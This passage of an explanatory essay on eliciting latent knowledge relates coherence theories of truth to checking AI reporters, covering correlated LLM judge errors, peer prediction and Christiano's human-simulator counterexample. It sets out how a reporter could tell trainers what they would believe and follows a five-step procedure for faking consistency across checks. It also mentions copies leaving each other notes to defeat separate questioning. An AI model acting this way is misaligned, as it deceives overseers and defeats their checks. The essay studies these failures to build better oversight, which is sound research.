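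Schlick and his colleague Otto Neurath disagreed about how firm such anchors are. Schlick held that knowledge touches reality in momentary observations, such as "here now blue", which leave no room for error. Neurath held that people may reject any report of an observation if it conflicts with too much else they accept. The vault example partly supports both views. "The screen shows a diamond" is about as secure as a statement can be, but people only infer from it that there is a diamond in the vault, and they may have to withdraw that conclusion if they learn that someone has tampered with the camera.

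All of this concerns what truth is, or what singles out one system as true. Even if coherence does neither, it could still be evidence of truth, under conditions we can state using probability theory.

### Relabelling

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that even if we knew which sentences are true, that would not settle what their words refer to.

His example is "A cat is on a mat". He defined two new terms, cat* and mat*, whose meanings depend on the facts:

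- If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, cats* are cherries and mats* are trees.
- If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, cats* are cats and mats* are mats.
- If no cat is on a mat, cats* are cherries and mats* are quarks.

"A cat* is on a mat*" is true in the first two cases and false in the third, since no cherry is on a quark. It is therefore true exactly when "A cat is on a mat" is true. Someone who used "cat" to mean cat* and "mat" to mean mat* would agree with everyone else, in every possible situation, about whether the sentence is true.

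This method works with any rule that swaps the objects in the world with one another. If we reassign each name to the object that replaced its old one, and adjust every predicate to match, every sentence keeps its truth value. Anchors can't rule out this relabelling, because they fix whether sentences are true, and the relabelling doesn't change that.

A relabelling that preserves every answer would do people little harm. If a reporter says that the diamond is gone exactly when it is gone, it matters little whether its words could also be read as referring to cherries. The dangerous relabellings preserve only the answers that people check. The network that called pedestrians red lights was right about every stop in training, and its mistake would have appeared only when it was used in the ambulance.

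The argument also applies to the direct translator's dictionary. Suppose people train a reporter by giving it a list of answers and asking for a dictionary that makes those answers true of the predictor's computation. In a large predictor, many ways of matching words to parts of the computation may make the whole list true, including any answers people got wrong. Only some of them match "diamond" to whatever the predictor uses to represent the diamond. A reporter could follow its dictionary exactly and still mislead people because the dictionary was wrong.

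One reply to Putnam is that causes fix reference. "Cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, led people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that "cause" can be relabelled just as "cat" can. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis objected that the causal connection itself fixes reference, whatever our sentences about it mean.

The Alignment Research Center considered a similar causal test of reporters. People change the predictor's internal state just enough to change the reporter's answer to one question, then rerun the later steps and check whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. A direct translator should pass, but so could a reporter that monitors one part of the computation for signs of such a change. When it detects one, it infers which change people intended and gives the answers a person would give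 if told about that change. Access to the predictor's workings therefore helps only if people can tell which parts represent the diamond.

Lewis also replied that some meanings are more natural than others. Cats form a natural class, while membership of cats* depends on where the cherries are. A training process that favours short descriptions would make a similar distinction, since a scrambled dictionary usually takes longer to specify. This counts against most relabellings, but hardly at all against reversing all 20 answers, which only adds a "not" to the truth. A single anchor rules out that reversal.

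## When agreement between checks is evidence of truth

The standard example of coherence as evidence of truth comes from a 1946 passage by the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Several rather unreliable witnesses separately tell the same story. No single report would persuade anyone. But witnesses who were wrong could have told any of a huge number of false stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all told the same one. Lewis compared this coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a very large lot several times in a row.

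Suppose one of 1,000 people committed a crime. Each witness names the right person 10 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 999 at random. If one witness names John, the chance that he did it is 10 percent. If a second witness independently names him too, the chance rises to about 92 percent.

"Independently" has an exact meaning here. The two reports are bound to be related if both witnesses saw John do it. They are independent if, once we know whether he did it, one report tells us nothing more about the other. Where A is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the two reports of it,

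P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A).

The second equation matters most for consistency checks, because it requires that when the claim is false, one witness's mistake does not make the other's more likely.

Lewis also required each report to have some credibility of its own. BonJour disagreed. He thought enough agreement between independent witnesses would be convincing even if no single report was evidence by itself. Olsson proved in 2002 that this is wrong under the definition above. If each report alone leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, so do two or ten together. For example, if ten people each toss a coin to decide whether to accuse John, and all ten accuse him, their agreement is no evidence against him. Michael Huemer, who had published an earlier version of this proof, later rejected it because he preferred other definitions of independence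 and credibility. Under his definitions, agreement can raise the probability of the claim, though he did not show that it must.

### Ten witnesses and one source

Now take a yes/no question that starts at even odds, and ten witnesses who are each right 70 percent of the time. All ten answer yes. If they are independent, each answer multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so the odds that yes is right are

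(0.7 / 0.3)^10 ≈ 4,800 to 1.

Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that all ten copied one source, which is also right 70 percent of the time. There are then two ways to get ten yeses, and the calculation has to include both:

- If yes is right, the chance of ten yeses is 0.9 × 0.7^10 + 0.1 × 0.7 ≈ 0.0954.
- If no is right, the chance of ten yeses is 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0300.

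The odds are 0.0954 / 0.0300, or about 3.2 to 1. A single witness would have given 2.3 to 1.

A small chance of copying greatly weakens agreement as evidence because independent witnesses of this quality all agree only about 3 percent of the time, while witnesses who copy always agree. Unanimity therefore raises the probability that the witnesses copied from 10 percent to about 80 percent.

| Witnesses, all answering yes | Odds if independent | Odds with a 10% chance of copying |
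|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| 4 | 30 to 1 | 7.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 4,800 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 23 million to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

After the fourth witness, each further yes weakens the case. If nine witnesses answered yes and one answered no, the case would be stronger than if all ten had agreed, because they could not all have copied the same source. The odds would then be about 880 to 1, though this is less reassuring if a few witnesses might have copied while the others did not. Ten unanimous witnesses would give odds of 1,000 to 1 only if the chance of copying were below about 1 in 13,000.

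Passing a thousand consistency checks is strong evidence that a story is true if a false story would have had to get past each check separately. But if there is even a modest chance that one trick gets a false story past all of them, that chance limits how strong the evidence can be, and adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps.

### Why more coherence need not mean more probable truth

If agreement can be evidence, it is tempting to think that a more coherent story is always more likely to be true. Philosophers have proposed several measures of coherence to make this idea precise. One divides the probability that two claims are both true by the probability that at least one is. Another, from Tomoji Shogenji, is

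P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)),

which measures how much more often the claims are true together than they would be by chance. The two can disagree. If two witnesses both name John, and another two both say that it was John, Paul or Mary, the first measure gives both pairs the top score. Shogenji's gives the first pair a higher score, because they agree on something more specific.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, argued that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two stories is more probable, other things being equal. Their proof uses pairs of stories for which the reliability of the witnesses determines which story is more probable. In an invented example, three independent witnesses each make one claim, and together the claims form either story A or story B. The first four rows give the probabilities before anyone has testified.

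| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 10% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 50% |
| All three false | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that the whole story is true, after reliable witnesses testify | 90% | 95% |
| Chance that the whole story is true, after weak witnesses testify | 40% | 36% |

A reliable witness here is a tenth as likely to make a claim when it is false as when it is true, and a weak one is half as likely. Let *x* be that fraction. The probability that story A is true is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1*x* + 0.8*x*³), and the probability that story B is true is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5*x*² + 0.4*x*³). With reliable witnesses, B is more likely to be true than A, because B can be false only if at least two witnesses are mistaken, and they seldom make even one mistake. Weak witnesses make mistakes often, so two of them could easily be wrong about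 B. A is then more likely to be true, because for A to be false, all three would usually have to be mistaken.

A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, so it ranks A and B in the same order regardless of who is testifying. Reliable witnesses are a counterexample if it ranks A first, and weak witnesses are a counterexample if it ranks B first.

Olsson, in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reached a similar conclusion by a logically unrelated proof. He considered two witnesses who make exactly the same claim, and allowed their agreement to change our opinion of how reliable they are. He showed that if a coherence measure's score for this pair depends on how probable the claim was beforehand, then for some initial estimate of the witnesses' reliability, a claim with a lower score is more likely to be true than one with a higher score.

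Both results hold even under conditions that favor the defenders of coherence. The witnesses are independent, each has some credibility, and their reliability is the same in the two cases compared. Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, suggested several ways to resist the results. One common reply is to hold more things equal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who keeps adding conditions may end up making coherence a sign of truth by definition. Staffan Angere's computer simulations support a more modest reply. For almost all the established measures, most cases with higher coherence were also more probable, so coherence may still be a useful rule of thumb.

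Consistency checks can still reject contradictory answers, but the points above are a reason not to trust a reporter just because its answers are the most consistent. The proofs also assume that answers are independent, whereas a reporter's answers all come from one system, which makes them more like one witness's long story than matching accounts from many witnesses.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

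People could try to get independent checks by asking several AI models instead of one. How well this works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. The average across pairs of models was 42 percent on the first leaderboard, compared with 13 percent if each model had picked a wrong answer at random. On the second it was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent.

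Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree on them more often than the random figures imply. But a tempting wrong answer is also a shared cause of error. Lewis's argument depends on false stories differing from one another, and these wrong answers tended to be the same.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on more of their mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

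Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions, so plain agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues corrected for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

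where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy.

They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

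Later studies express the loss as a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, their effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

The effective number of judges is *n* when *r* is 0 and one when *r* is 1. For any fixed *r* above zero, it never exceeds 1/*r*, however many judges there are.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 problems about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as right if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on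 51 problems, but fewer than one such problem would be expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Some of these problems were ambiguous, and the human majority may not be a fair standard for them. But even on problems where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges.

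*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included more recent models, which had to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 combinations of model and prompt and found that changing the prompt added much less than changing the model family.

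| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts combined | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Models' errors can be correlated even when the models share no flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions. Even perfect forecasters would share many errors of this kind, because when something unlikely happened, they would all have given it a low probability.

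Mixing strong and weak models made their errors less alike, but a good panel needs more than independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number of independent models, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of three leading models from different companies was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed panel.

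The average correlation between judges' votes can also hide shared errors. Hossain and colleagues constructed cases in which a group of judges with a shared weakness pulled the majority towards the wrong answer. As they added more of these cases, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel counted as more independent under the formula even though its majority verdicts had become less reliable.

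### Paying for agreement

So far the witnesses have had no reason to coordinate, but a model rewarded during training for passing checks does. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem as peer prediction, which pays people based on how their reports compare with other people's when nobody knows the right answers.

The simplest scheme pays two students when they give an essay the same grade. They can collect every time by calling all essays good. A better scheme subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which it estimates from their grades on different essays:

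payment = agreement on the same essay − agreement expected by chance.

Suppose half the essays are good, and a student who reads carefully grades 90 percent of them correctly. Two careful students agree on 82 percent of essays and would agree on 50 percent by chance, so each earns an average of 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 per essay. Two students who call every essay good agree on 100 percent, but they would also agree on 100 percent by chance, so they earn nothing.

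Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) pointed out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that such schemes assume students have only one thing to report, but students can also see at a glance how long an essay is. If half the essays are long, and everyone calls the long ones good and the short ones bad, they always agree, and half of that agreement is attributed to chance. Each student earns 0.50 without reading the essays, which is more than they would earn by reading carefully.

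They proved that no scheme of this kind can rule the problem out. Such a scheme uses only the reports, so it can't distinguish reports that track quality from reports that track length unless it is built with advance knowledge of what reports of quality should look like. For any scheme, honest grading is not the best outcome for everyone in some situations. If careful reading takes effort and looking at the length takes none, everyone would be better off grading by length in some situations. The theorems don't establish how common these situations are.

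Their remedy is to have a trusted grader mark some essays. The scheme pays students for matching the trusted grade on those essays and a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose a match pays 1, careful reading takes effort equivalent to 0.1 per essay, length is unrelated to quality, and the trusted grader is always right. A careful student then matches the trusted grade 90 percent of the time and a careless one 50 percent, so careful reading raises the expected payment for a marked essay by 0.4. Careful reading is worthwhile if the trusted grader marks at least a quarter of the essays (0.1 / 0.4).

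Gao and colleagues proved that using peer prediction on the other essays increases the number of trusted grades, or anchors, needed. Their proof covers every peer prediction scheme they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the reports, under fairly mild conditions. In this example, the trusted grader would have to mark at least 48 percent of the essays before honest grading earned everyone a higher reward than grading by length. Peer prediction rewards students for agreeing with each other, so it strengthens whatever habit they share.

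In the vault example, what the screen shows is an obvious signal that is easy for a reporter to use. Several reporters could agree perfectly by describing the screen and omitting everything else the predictor has inferred.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on language models. A small model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant is to give a certain answer, first without help and then after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

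log P(answer | other participant's answer) − log P(answer).

An answer that doubles the probability earns log 2. The idea is that a participant who knows the truth can help the expert predict the right answers and other participants' likely mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters and no answer key. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Asking a judge with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers directly worked less well.

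The scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical subjects but −0.56 for general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Larger experts could also do worse. In one test, scores from an expert with 7 billion parameters were slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

The method was even weaker when many participants lied. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single liar scored worse than the honest participants, but when two or three lied, the liars scored better. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants lied.

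Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is the stable outcome with the highest reward if everyone starts from the same beliefs about how answers are related. Their proof assumes that each participant has a single private answer, which it either reports or distorts, an assumption Gao and colleagues had challenged. The proof also covers only one participant lying alone, not several lying together, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

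### Questioning copies separately

Police question suspects separately so that they can't adjust their stories to match. Complexity theory makes this idea exact with two provers who cannot communicate, and Christiano and colleagues compared separate runs of a reporter to such provers.

Suppose two provers claim they can colour the dots in a network with three colours so that no two connected dots match. The network is too large for a verifier to check the whole colouring. Instead, the verifier picks one connection at random, asks the first prover for the colours of its two dots, and asks the second for the colour of one of them. The provers pass if the first names two different colours and the second gives the same colour as the first for the dot they were both asked about.

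A single prover that heard both questions could always pass by making up two different colours and repeating one of them. It could make up new colours in the next round.

Two separated provers cannot do this. The second hears only the name of a dot, so its plan amounts to one fixed colouring of the whole network. If no proper colouring exists, that plan gives the same colour to both ends of at least one connection. When the verifier picks that connection, the first prover must name two different colours, which contradicts the second prover's plan for at least one of the two dots. The verifier asks the second prover about a contradicted dot at least half the time. With 100 connections, the provers fail at least one round in 200 on average, and their chance of passing 1,000 rounds in a row is below 1 percent.

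In general, separating the provers lets the verifier check much more. With one prover, it can check any claim that a computer could settle using a moderate amount of memory, even if that would take an enormous amount of time. With two separated provers, it can check claims whose proofs are far too long for it to read, as László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990.

The proof still holds if the provers agree on a complete strategy beforehand. It assumes only that they cannot communicate once the questioning begins, and that neither can work out what the other has been asked. Copies of one model can therefore serve as the provers, even though identical training amounts to agreeing on a strategy in advance.

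Copies may still break these rules by leaving each other notes in shared files or memory. A copy might also guess the other's question from its own, for instance if people always compare the vault with an intact screen to the same vault with a ripped one. In either case, the two copies have much the same advantage as the single prover who heard both questions. Choosing the comparisons at random and wiping the memory between runs would help.

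A larger problem remains even with perfect separation. The colouring test catches the provers because the graph has no proper colouring. If it had several, the provers could pass with any of them, and the test wouldn't show which one they chose. A coherent false story about the vault is like one of those colourings, so two copies that both tell it will never contradict each other.

Ordinary police questioning can sometimes catch a story like this, because suspects who had no chance to prepare would probably not invent the same one. Their agreement is then evidence of the kind Lewis described. Copies of a model lose all of this benefit, since whatever leads one to a false story will tend to lead the others to the same story. Even near-copies lose much of it. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39,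 compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge to a panel raised the panel's effective number of judges by only 0.11.

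## A model that tells people what they would believe

The score that people train a model on could lead every copy of it to the same false story. Christiano based his own counterexample on this in 2020. To train a model to talk about things they can't check, people need a score for its answers that they can work out themselves. In the Alice example, the score might depend on whether the model predicts her words correctly and whether its account of her thoughts is plausible and consistent. A model that knows enough about people can predict the score each answer would get and give the answer that would score best.

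Let L(*x*, *y*) be the penalty that the trainers would give to answer *y* to question *x*. The policy is:

for each *x*, output the *y* that makes L(*x*, *y*) smallest.

In effect, this replaces "Is Alice happy?" with "Which answer to 'Is Alice happy?' would the trainers like best?" Nobody can check an answer to the original question, but the trainers can check an answer to the new one because it is about their own scoring. A model that predicts only checkable facts can therefore already answer the new question.

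The best-scoring policy is much simpler than one that makes up a story about Alice. It uses what the model knows about the trainers. Christiano thought specifying the swap might be much simpler than specifying how to put Alice's thoughts into words.

The policy works well only for capable models. A model that misjudges its trainers will often choose badly, and honest reporting could beat it. But a model that predicts the penalties perfectly always picks the answer with the smallest one, so no reporter can beat it. Where trainers can check the answer, the true answer usually has the smallest penalty, and honest reporting can tie. It falls behind wherever the truth looks slightly wrong to the trainers. Christiano expected the policy to do at least as well as honesty by the time models reached human level.

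Any consistency check that people add becomes part of L, so the best-scoring answers change and the policy changes to match them. The checks make the search harder because the answers now have to fit together, but Christiano thought this complicated the argument only a little.

The same counterexample could defeat other ways of training a reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered up to $50,000 for training strategies that could withstand the known counterexamples, and warned entrants about cases where "you get what you train for". Anyone who proposed training on a penalty L had to explain why a model would not learn to choose its answers to minimise L, or why the strategy would work even if it did. The Center suspected the penalty would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers. If a strategy based on answers alone did work,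 the Center thought it would most plausibly make the penalty computationally hard to game, perhaps through consistency checks.

Giving people AI assistants does not remove the problem. In the Center's version, people already have assistants that run experiments and find arguments within a limited computing budget. The policy predicts what people will conclude with that help, so it can still mislead them whenever the predictor has inferred something that they and their assistants have not.

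People could also hide some of the checks. Christiano and colleagues suggest training some reporters on data withheld from the predictor, so that the model can't infer exactly how capable the evaluators are. This should make the best-scoring answer harder to predict, though the model could still use general patterns in what people find suspicious.

### How an ordinary simulator gives itself away

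The human simulator in the vault is a less thorough version of this policy, because it answers questions about each video without regard to its answers about the others. People can catch it by adding up its answers over many cases, as in the memory reads example.

In that example, the predictor gives tampering a 49 percent chance and people give it 1 percent, while both give a successful defence a 1 percent chance. The diamond will look safe only if there was tampering, a successful defence or both. People therefore think there is about a 2 percent chance that it will look safe, while the predictor puts the chance at about 50 percent.

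When the diamond looks safe, a person gives each explanation about a 50 percent chance, but gives only about a 0.5 percent chance to both being true, since either one is enough to explain the picture. When the diamond is visibly gone, the person rules out both explanations.

The human simulator copies these judgements, but half of the predictor's videos show a safe diamond. Its average of 25 percent for each event is therefore 50% × 50%, and its average for both together is 0.5% × 50% = 0.25%. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 percent, which is the figure for the safe-looking cases alone. The argument works with either.)

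The table shows what the two reporters' probabilities add up to over 400 cases, in round numbers.

| In 400 cases with the memory reads | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond looks safe | 200 | 200 |
| Tampering | 100 | 196 |
| Successful defence | 100 | 4 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 25 | 2 |

The size of the human simulator's discrepancy, one coincidence where chance predicts 25, follows a simple rule. If people treat the two events as unrelated, then in the human simulator's answers

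overlap = overlap expected by chance × (*s* / *q*),

where *s* is how often people expect the diamond to look safe and *q* is how often it does look safe in the predictor's videos. Here *s*/*q* is 2/50, or 1/25.

The reported events can also coincide too often. Suppose people think tampering and a successful defence each have a 50 percent chance, and so expect the diamond to look safe 75 percent of the time, but it looks safe only 30 percent of the time. The human simulator will then report each event in 20 percent of cases and both in 10 percent, whereas independent events would coincide in only 4 percent.

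People can work out which discrepancy to look for. For each of many cases, they ask the reporter to answer yes or no to whether there were memory reads, whether anyone tampered with the camera, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. They then count how often each of the 16 possible combinations of answers occurs. The counts show how often the diamond looks safe after memory reads. By comparing that with what they would expect, people can identify the correlation a human simulator would produce and penalise it. They don't need to know whether the diamond was safe in any particular case.

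Someone has to notice the memory reads and think of sorting the cases by them, which Christiano and colleagues concede might take a lot of work. But the tally has an advantage over comparing an intact screen with a ripped one, because it doesn't require a visible failure similar to the hidden one. The Alignment Research Center asked entrants to plan for a worse case, in which the tampering is undetectable, nothing people do afterwards will reveal it, and they can't recognise any similarity between it and detectable tampering.

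Another way to expose a human simulator might be to look for its model of people. A reporter that contains one should help predict people in other tasks, while a direct translator should not. The Alignment Research Center replied that the model of people could be scrambled, so that it worked inside the reporter but did badly on those other tasks. Unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so this test can't distinguish such a reporter from a direct translator.

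### Removing the evidence

To get past the tally, a simulator has to play the "look consistent game", adjusting its answers so that they also fit together across cases. Christiano and colleagues sketch how a check-passing simulator could do this:

1. Start with what a person would believe about the current case.
2. Find a feature of the case, such as the memory reads, and two events that an ordinary simulator would make look suspiciously related.
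3. Work out whether those events would coincide too often or too seldom.
4. Shift the probabilities to compensate, without changing what the camera shows.
5. Repeat this for other features and events until the improvement on the checks outweighs the loss from departing from the person's own judgement.

In the memory example, the simulator still has to account for about 200 cases in which the diamond looks safe. It can report tampering in 117 cases, a successful defence in 117 and both in 34. Unrelated events with those totals would coincide 34 times, so the tally shows no inconsistency. But compared with the direct translator, the simulator reports 117 successful defences instead of four, and 79 fewer cases of tampering.

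The same change makes its individual answers less convincing. When the diamond looks safe, the simulator now gives a 17 percent chance that there was both tampering and a successful defence, while a person would give 0.5 percent. The last step of the procedure weighs this loss against the gain.

Many other stories pass the tally too. If *t* is the reported rate of tampering and *d* the reported rate of successful defence, the events look unrelated whenever

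(1 − *t*) × (1 − *d*) = the share of cases in which the diamond is visibly gone.

That share is 50.5 percent. The truth fits, because 0.51 × 0.99 ≈ 0.505. So does its mirror image, in which the vault stops the thief 49 percent of the time and tampering happens 1 percent of the time. From the totals, people can infer that memory reads help either with tampering or with protecting the diamond, but not which.

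Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to establish the truth. In practice, people choose between consistent stories partly on other grounds, such as trusting simple models that have worked before.

Training that penalises computation will also still favour honesty if the cheating strategy takes more computation than honest reporting. Every step of the procedure except the third depends only on the model of the person, so the computation for those steps need not grow with the predictor. The third step involves working out whether the events would coincide too seldom, which requires information that the diamond looks safe more often after memory reads than people expect. The obvious way to get that information is to run the predictor on many other cases with memory reads. With an enormous predictor,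 this might take more computation than translating honestly.

A model of intermediate size could avoid that computation. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the person's model of the world has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10^12 × *N*. If the compute for a run is proportional to model size, a million runs of the intermediate model take 1/500,000 of the compute for one run of the predictor. The intermediate model only has to represent roughly where people's expectations are wrong.

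### Could so small a model know enough?

In an online discussion of the report, one participant doubted that the simulator could pass all the checks. Some plans use tricks that the intermediate model can recognize, such as the memory reads. The simulator and the direct translator both pass the checks on these plans, and the simulator incurs a smaller penalty. But other plans might use stranger hacks that only the full predictor can recognize. The simulator could not correct its answers for those, so it would fail checks that the direct translator passes. The participant argued that, with the right balance of penalties, the direct translator should score better overall.

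Another participant, defending the counterexample, agreed that the simulator would be slightly less consistent but expected its savings to make up for it. The objector asked why the difference would be slight, since a model twice the size of a person's would probably fix only a small fraction of the errors that a model a trillion times larger would reveal. The defender answered that the larger model would not predict that much better. The most suspicious correlations come from people's biggest errors, which the intermediate model would probably detect too, and even a rough estimate of their size would remove most of the correlation.

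The memory example gives this reply some support. Suppose the intermediate model puts the chance that the diamond looks safe at 40 percent instead of 50. The simulator will report each event about 113 times and both together about 25 times, compared with the 32 expected by chance. That shortfall of seven cases is down from 24 for the ordinary simulator. If the estimate is 30 percent, the shortfall is about 12. A rough estimate therefore removes much of the evidence, but a long enough tally could still reveal the rest. The reply also depends on the intermediate model accounting for the trick at all, which it doesn't do in the objector's stranger hacks.

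The objector also considered a hybrid that uses the intermediate model for easy questions and translates honestly for hard ones. The hybrid would need a way to tell, without much computation, which questions were easy. When it compared the current case with other cases involving memory reads, some of those might also involve a more unusual hack, and then it would have to translate anyway. Also, if the intermediate model understood everything relevant to a question, reporting its answer would take less work than faking correlations. The objector thought a reporter like this would be acceptable, since its answers would be honest on both kinds of question.

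Whether training favours the simulator depends largely on how heavily it penalises inconsistency compared with computation. The simulator saves more computation as the predictor grows, while its remaining inconsistency has a limit. For any fixed balance between the two penalties, a large enough predictor therefore gives the simulator the lower total penalty. Ranking reporters by consistency first, and using computation only to break ties, could avoid this. The defender objected that the simulator might be the more consistent reporter, because people are wrong about some correlations.

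Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight". They have not specified the checks and the cheating procedure precisely enough to prove that the procedure works. The objector asked whether the counterexample would survive a check on which the direct translator always did best. The defender suspected it would but wasn't sure, and wanted to see any concrete check that looked workable.

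### When honest answers fail

The second premise of the argument for honesty, that the truth passes the checks, can fail even in the memory example. The tally there assumes that tampering and a successful defence are unrelated, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the vault may have the resources for only one of the two. The direct translator would then never report both, although about two such reports in 400 cases would be expected by chance. That is a small negative correlation, which is what people are penalising.

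An ordinary human simulator would still look much worse, with a shortfall of 24, but the check-passing simulator can look better than the honest reporter by reporting exactly the overlap people expect.

Christiano and colleagues also imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while the people questioning it blame miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, the researchers think the AI should say that miasma was present, because the pattern people call miasma reflects something real. But suppose people check its answers against their belief that illness never spreads in a room that smells clean. An honest reporter will fail this check whenever someone catches flu from a handshake in such a room, while a human simulator can pass by reporting a faint smell that nobody noticed.

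When a check is mistaken like this, a simulator that predicts the checks well still gives the answer that passes, so every such mistake counts against the direct translator alone. The mistakes therefore do not cancel out as random scoring errors would.

Adding checks can make this worse. Suppose 1 percent of checks rest on a false belief, and an honest reporter fails each of those. If the mistakes are unrelated, the reporter has about a 37 percent chance of passing all of 100 checks and a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all of 1,000. The first premise relies on many checks to rule out false stories, but an honest reporter will probably fail at least one check when there are that many.

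Purely logical checks don't have this problem, but people also need checks based on how the vault works, and those can be wrong.

People could loosen the checks by requiring only that a probability fall between 20 and 60 percent, or that one event make another more likely, instead of insisting on an exact probability. Honest answers would then fail less often, but so would false ones. Christiano and colleagues had no general way to allow for people's mistakes without making the checks trivial, and they were not sure that the checks should be about probabilities. They put the problem aside because they didn't think it was the main obstacle. They did not know how to build a training method even from a simple check that an honest reporter passed perfectly.

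Anchors can correct some of the mistakes. If someone inspects the camera by hand after a few hundred plans with memory reads, people will learn that tampering is common and can update their expectations. Without an anchor, a failed check looks the same whether the reporter is dishonest or people are wrong about the world.

### Why the answers are consistent

Two reporters can pass the same checks for different reasons, and Christiano and colleagues proposed examining those reasons. For example, people believe that an object usually falls when someone lets go of it. To predict videos well, the predictor must have some internal structure that corresponds to this regularity. A direct translator's answers fit the belief because they expose that structure, whereas a human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for explanations that people would accept and the objects in the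 videos do usually fall.

In 2021 this was probably the approach to ELK that most excited Christiano and colleagues, though they admitted it was vague. They hoped it would be very hard to game. If a reporter found a clever way to look consistent, it would often be consistent because it reasoned about what the trainers expected, and examining the reasons for its consistency might reveal that.

They think of a reason as a way to verify that answers will be consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole system on many inputs and see whether the answers agree, as consistency checks already do. A better reason would be based on something inside the model. Suppose one artificial neuron represents the diamond being in the room after 10 minutes, another represents it being there after 11 minutes, and the two are strongly connected. That connection would explain why a reporter that reads both neurons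 usually gives the same answer for both times.

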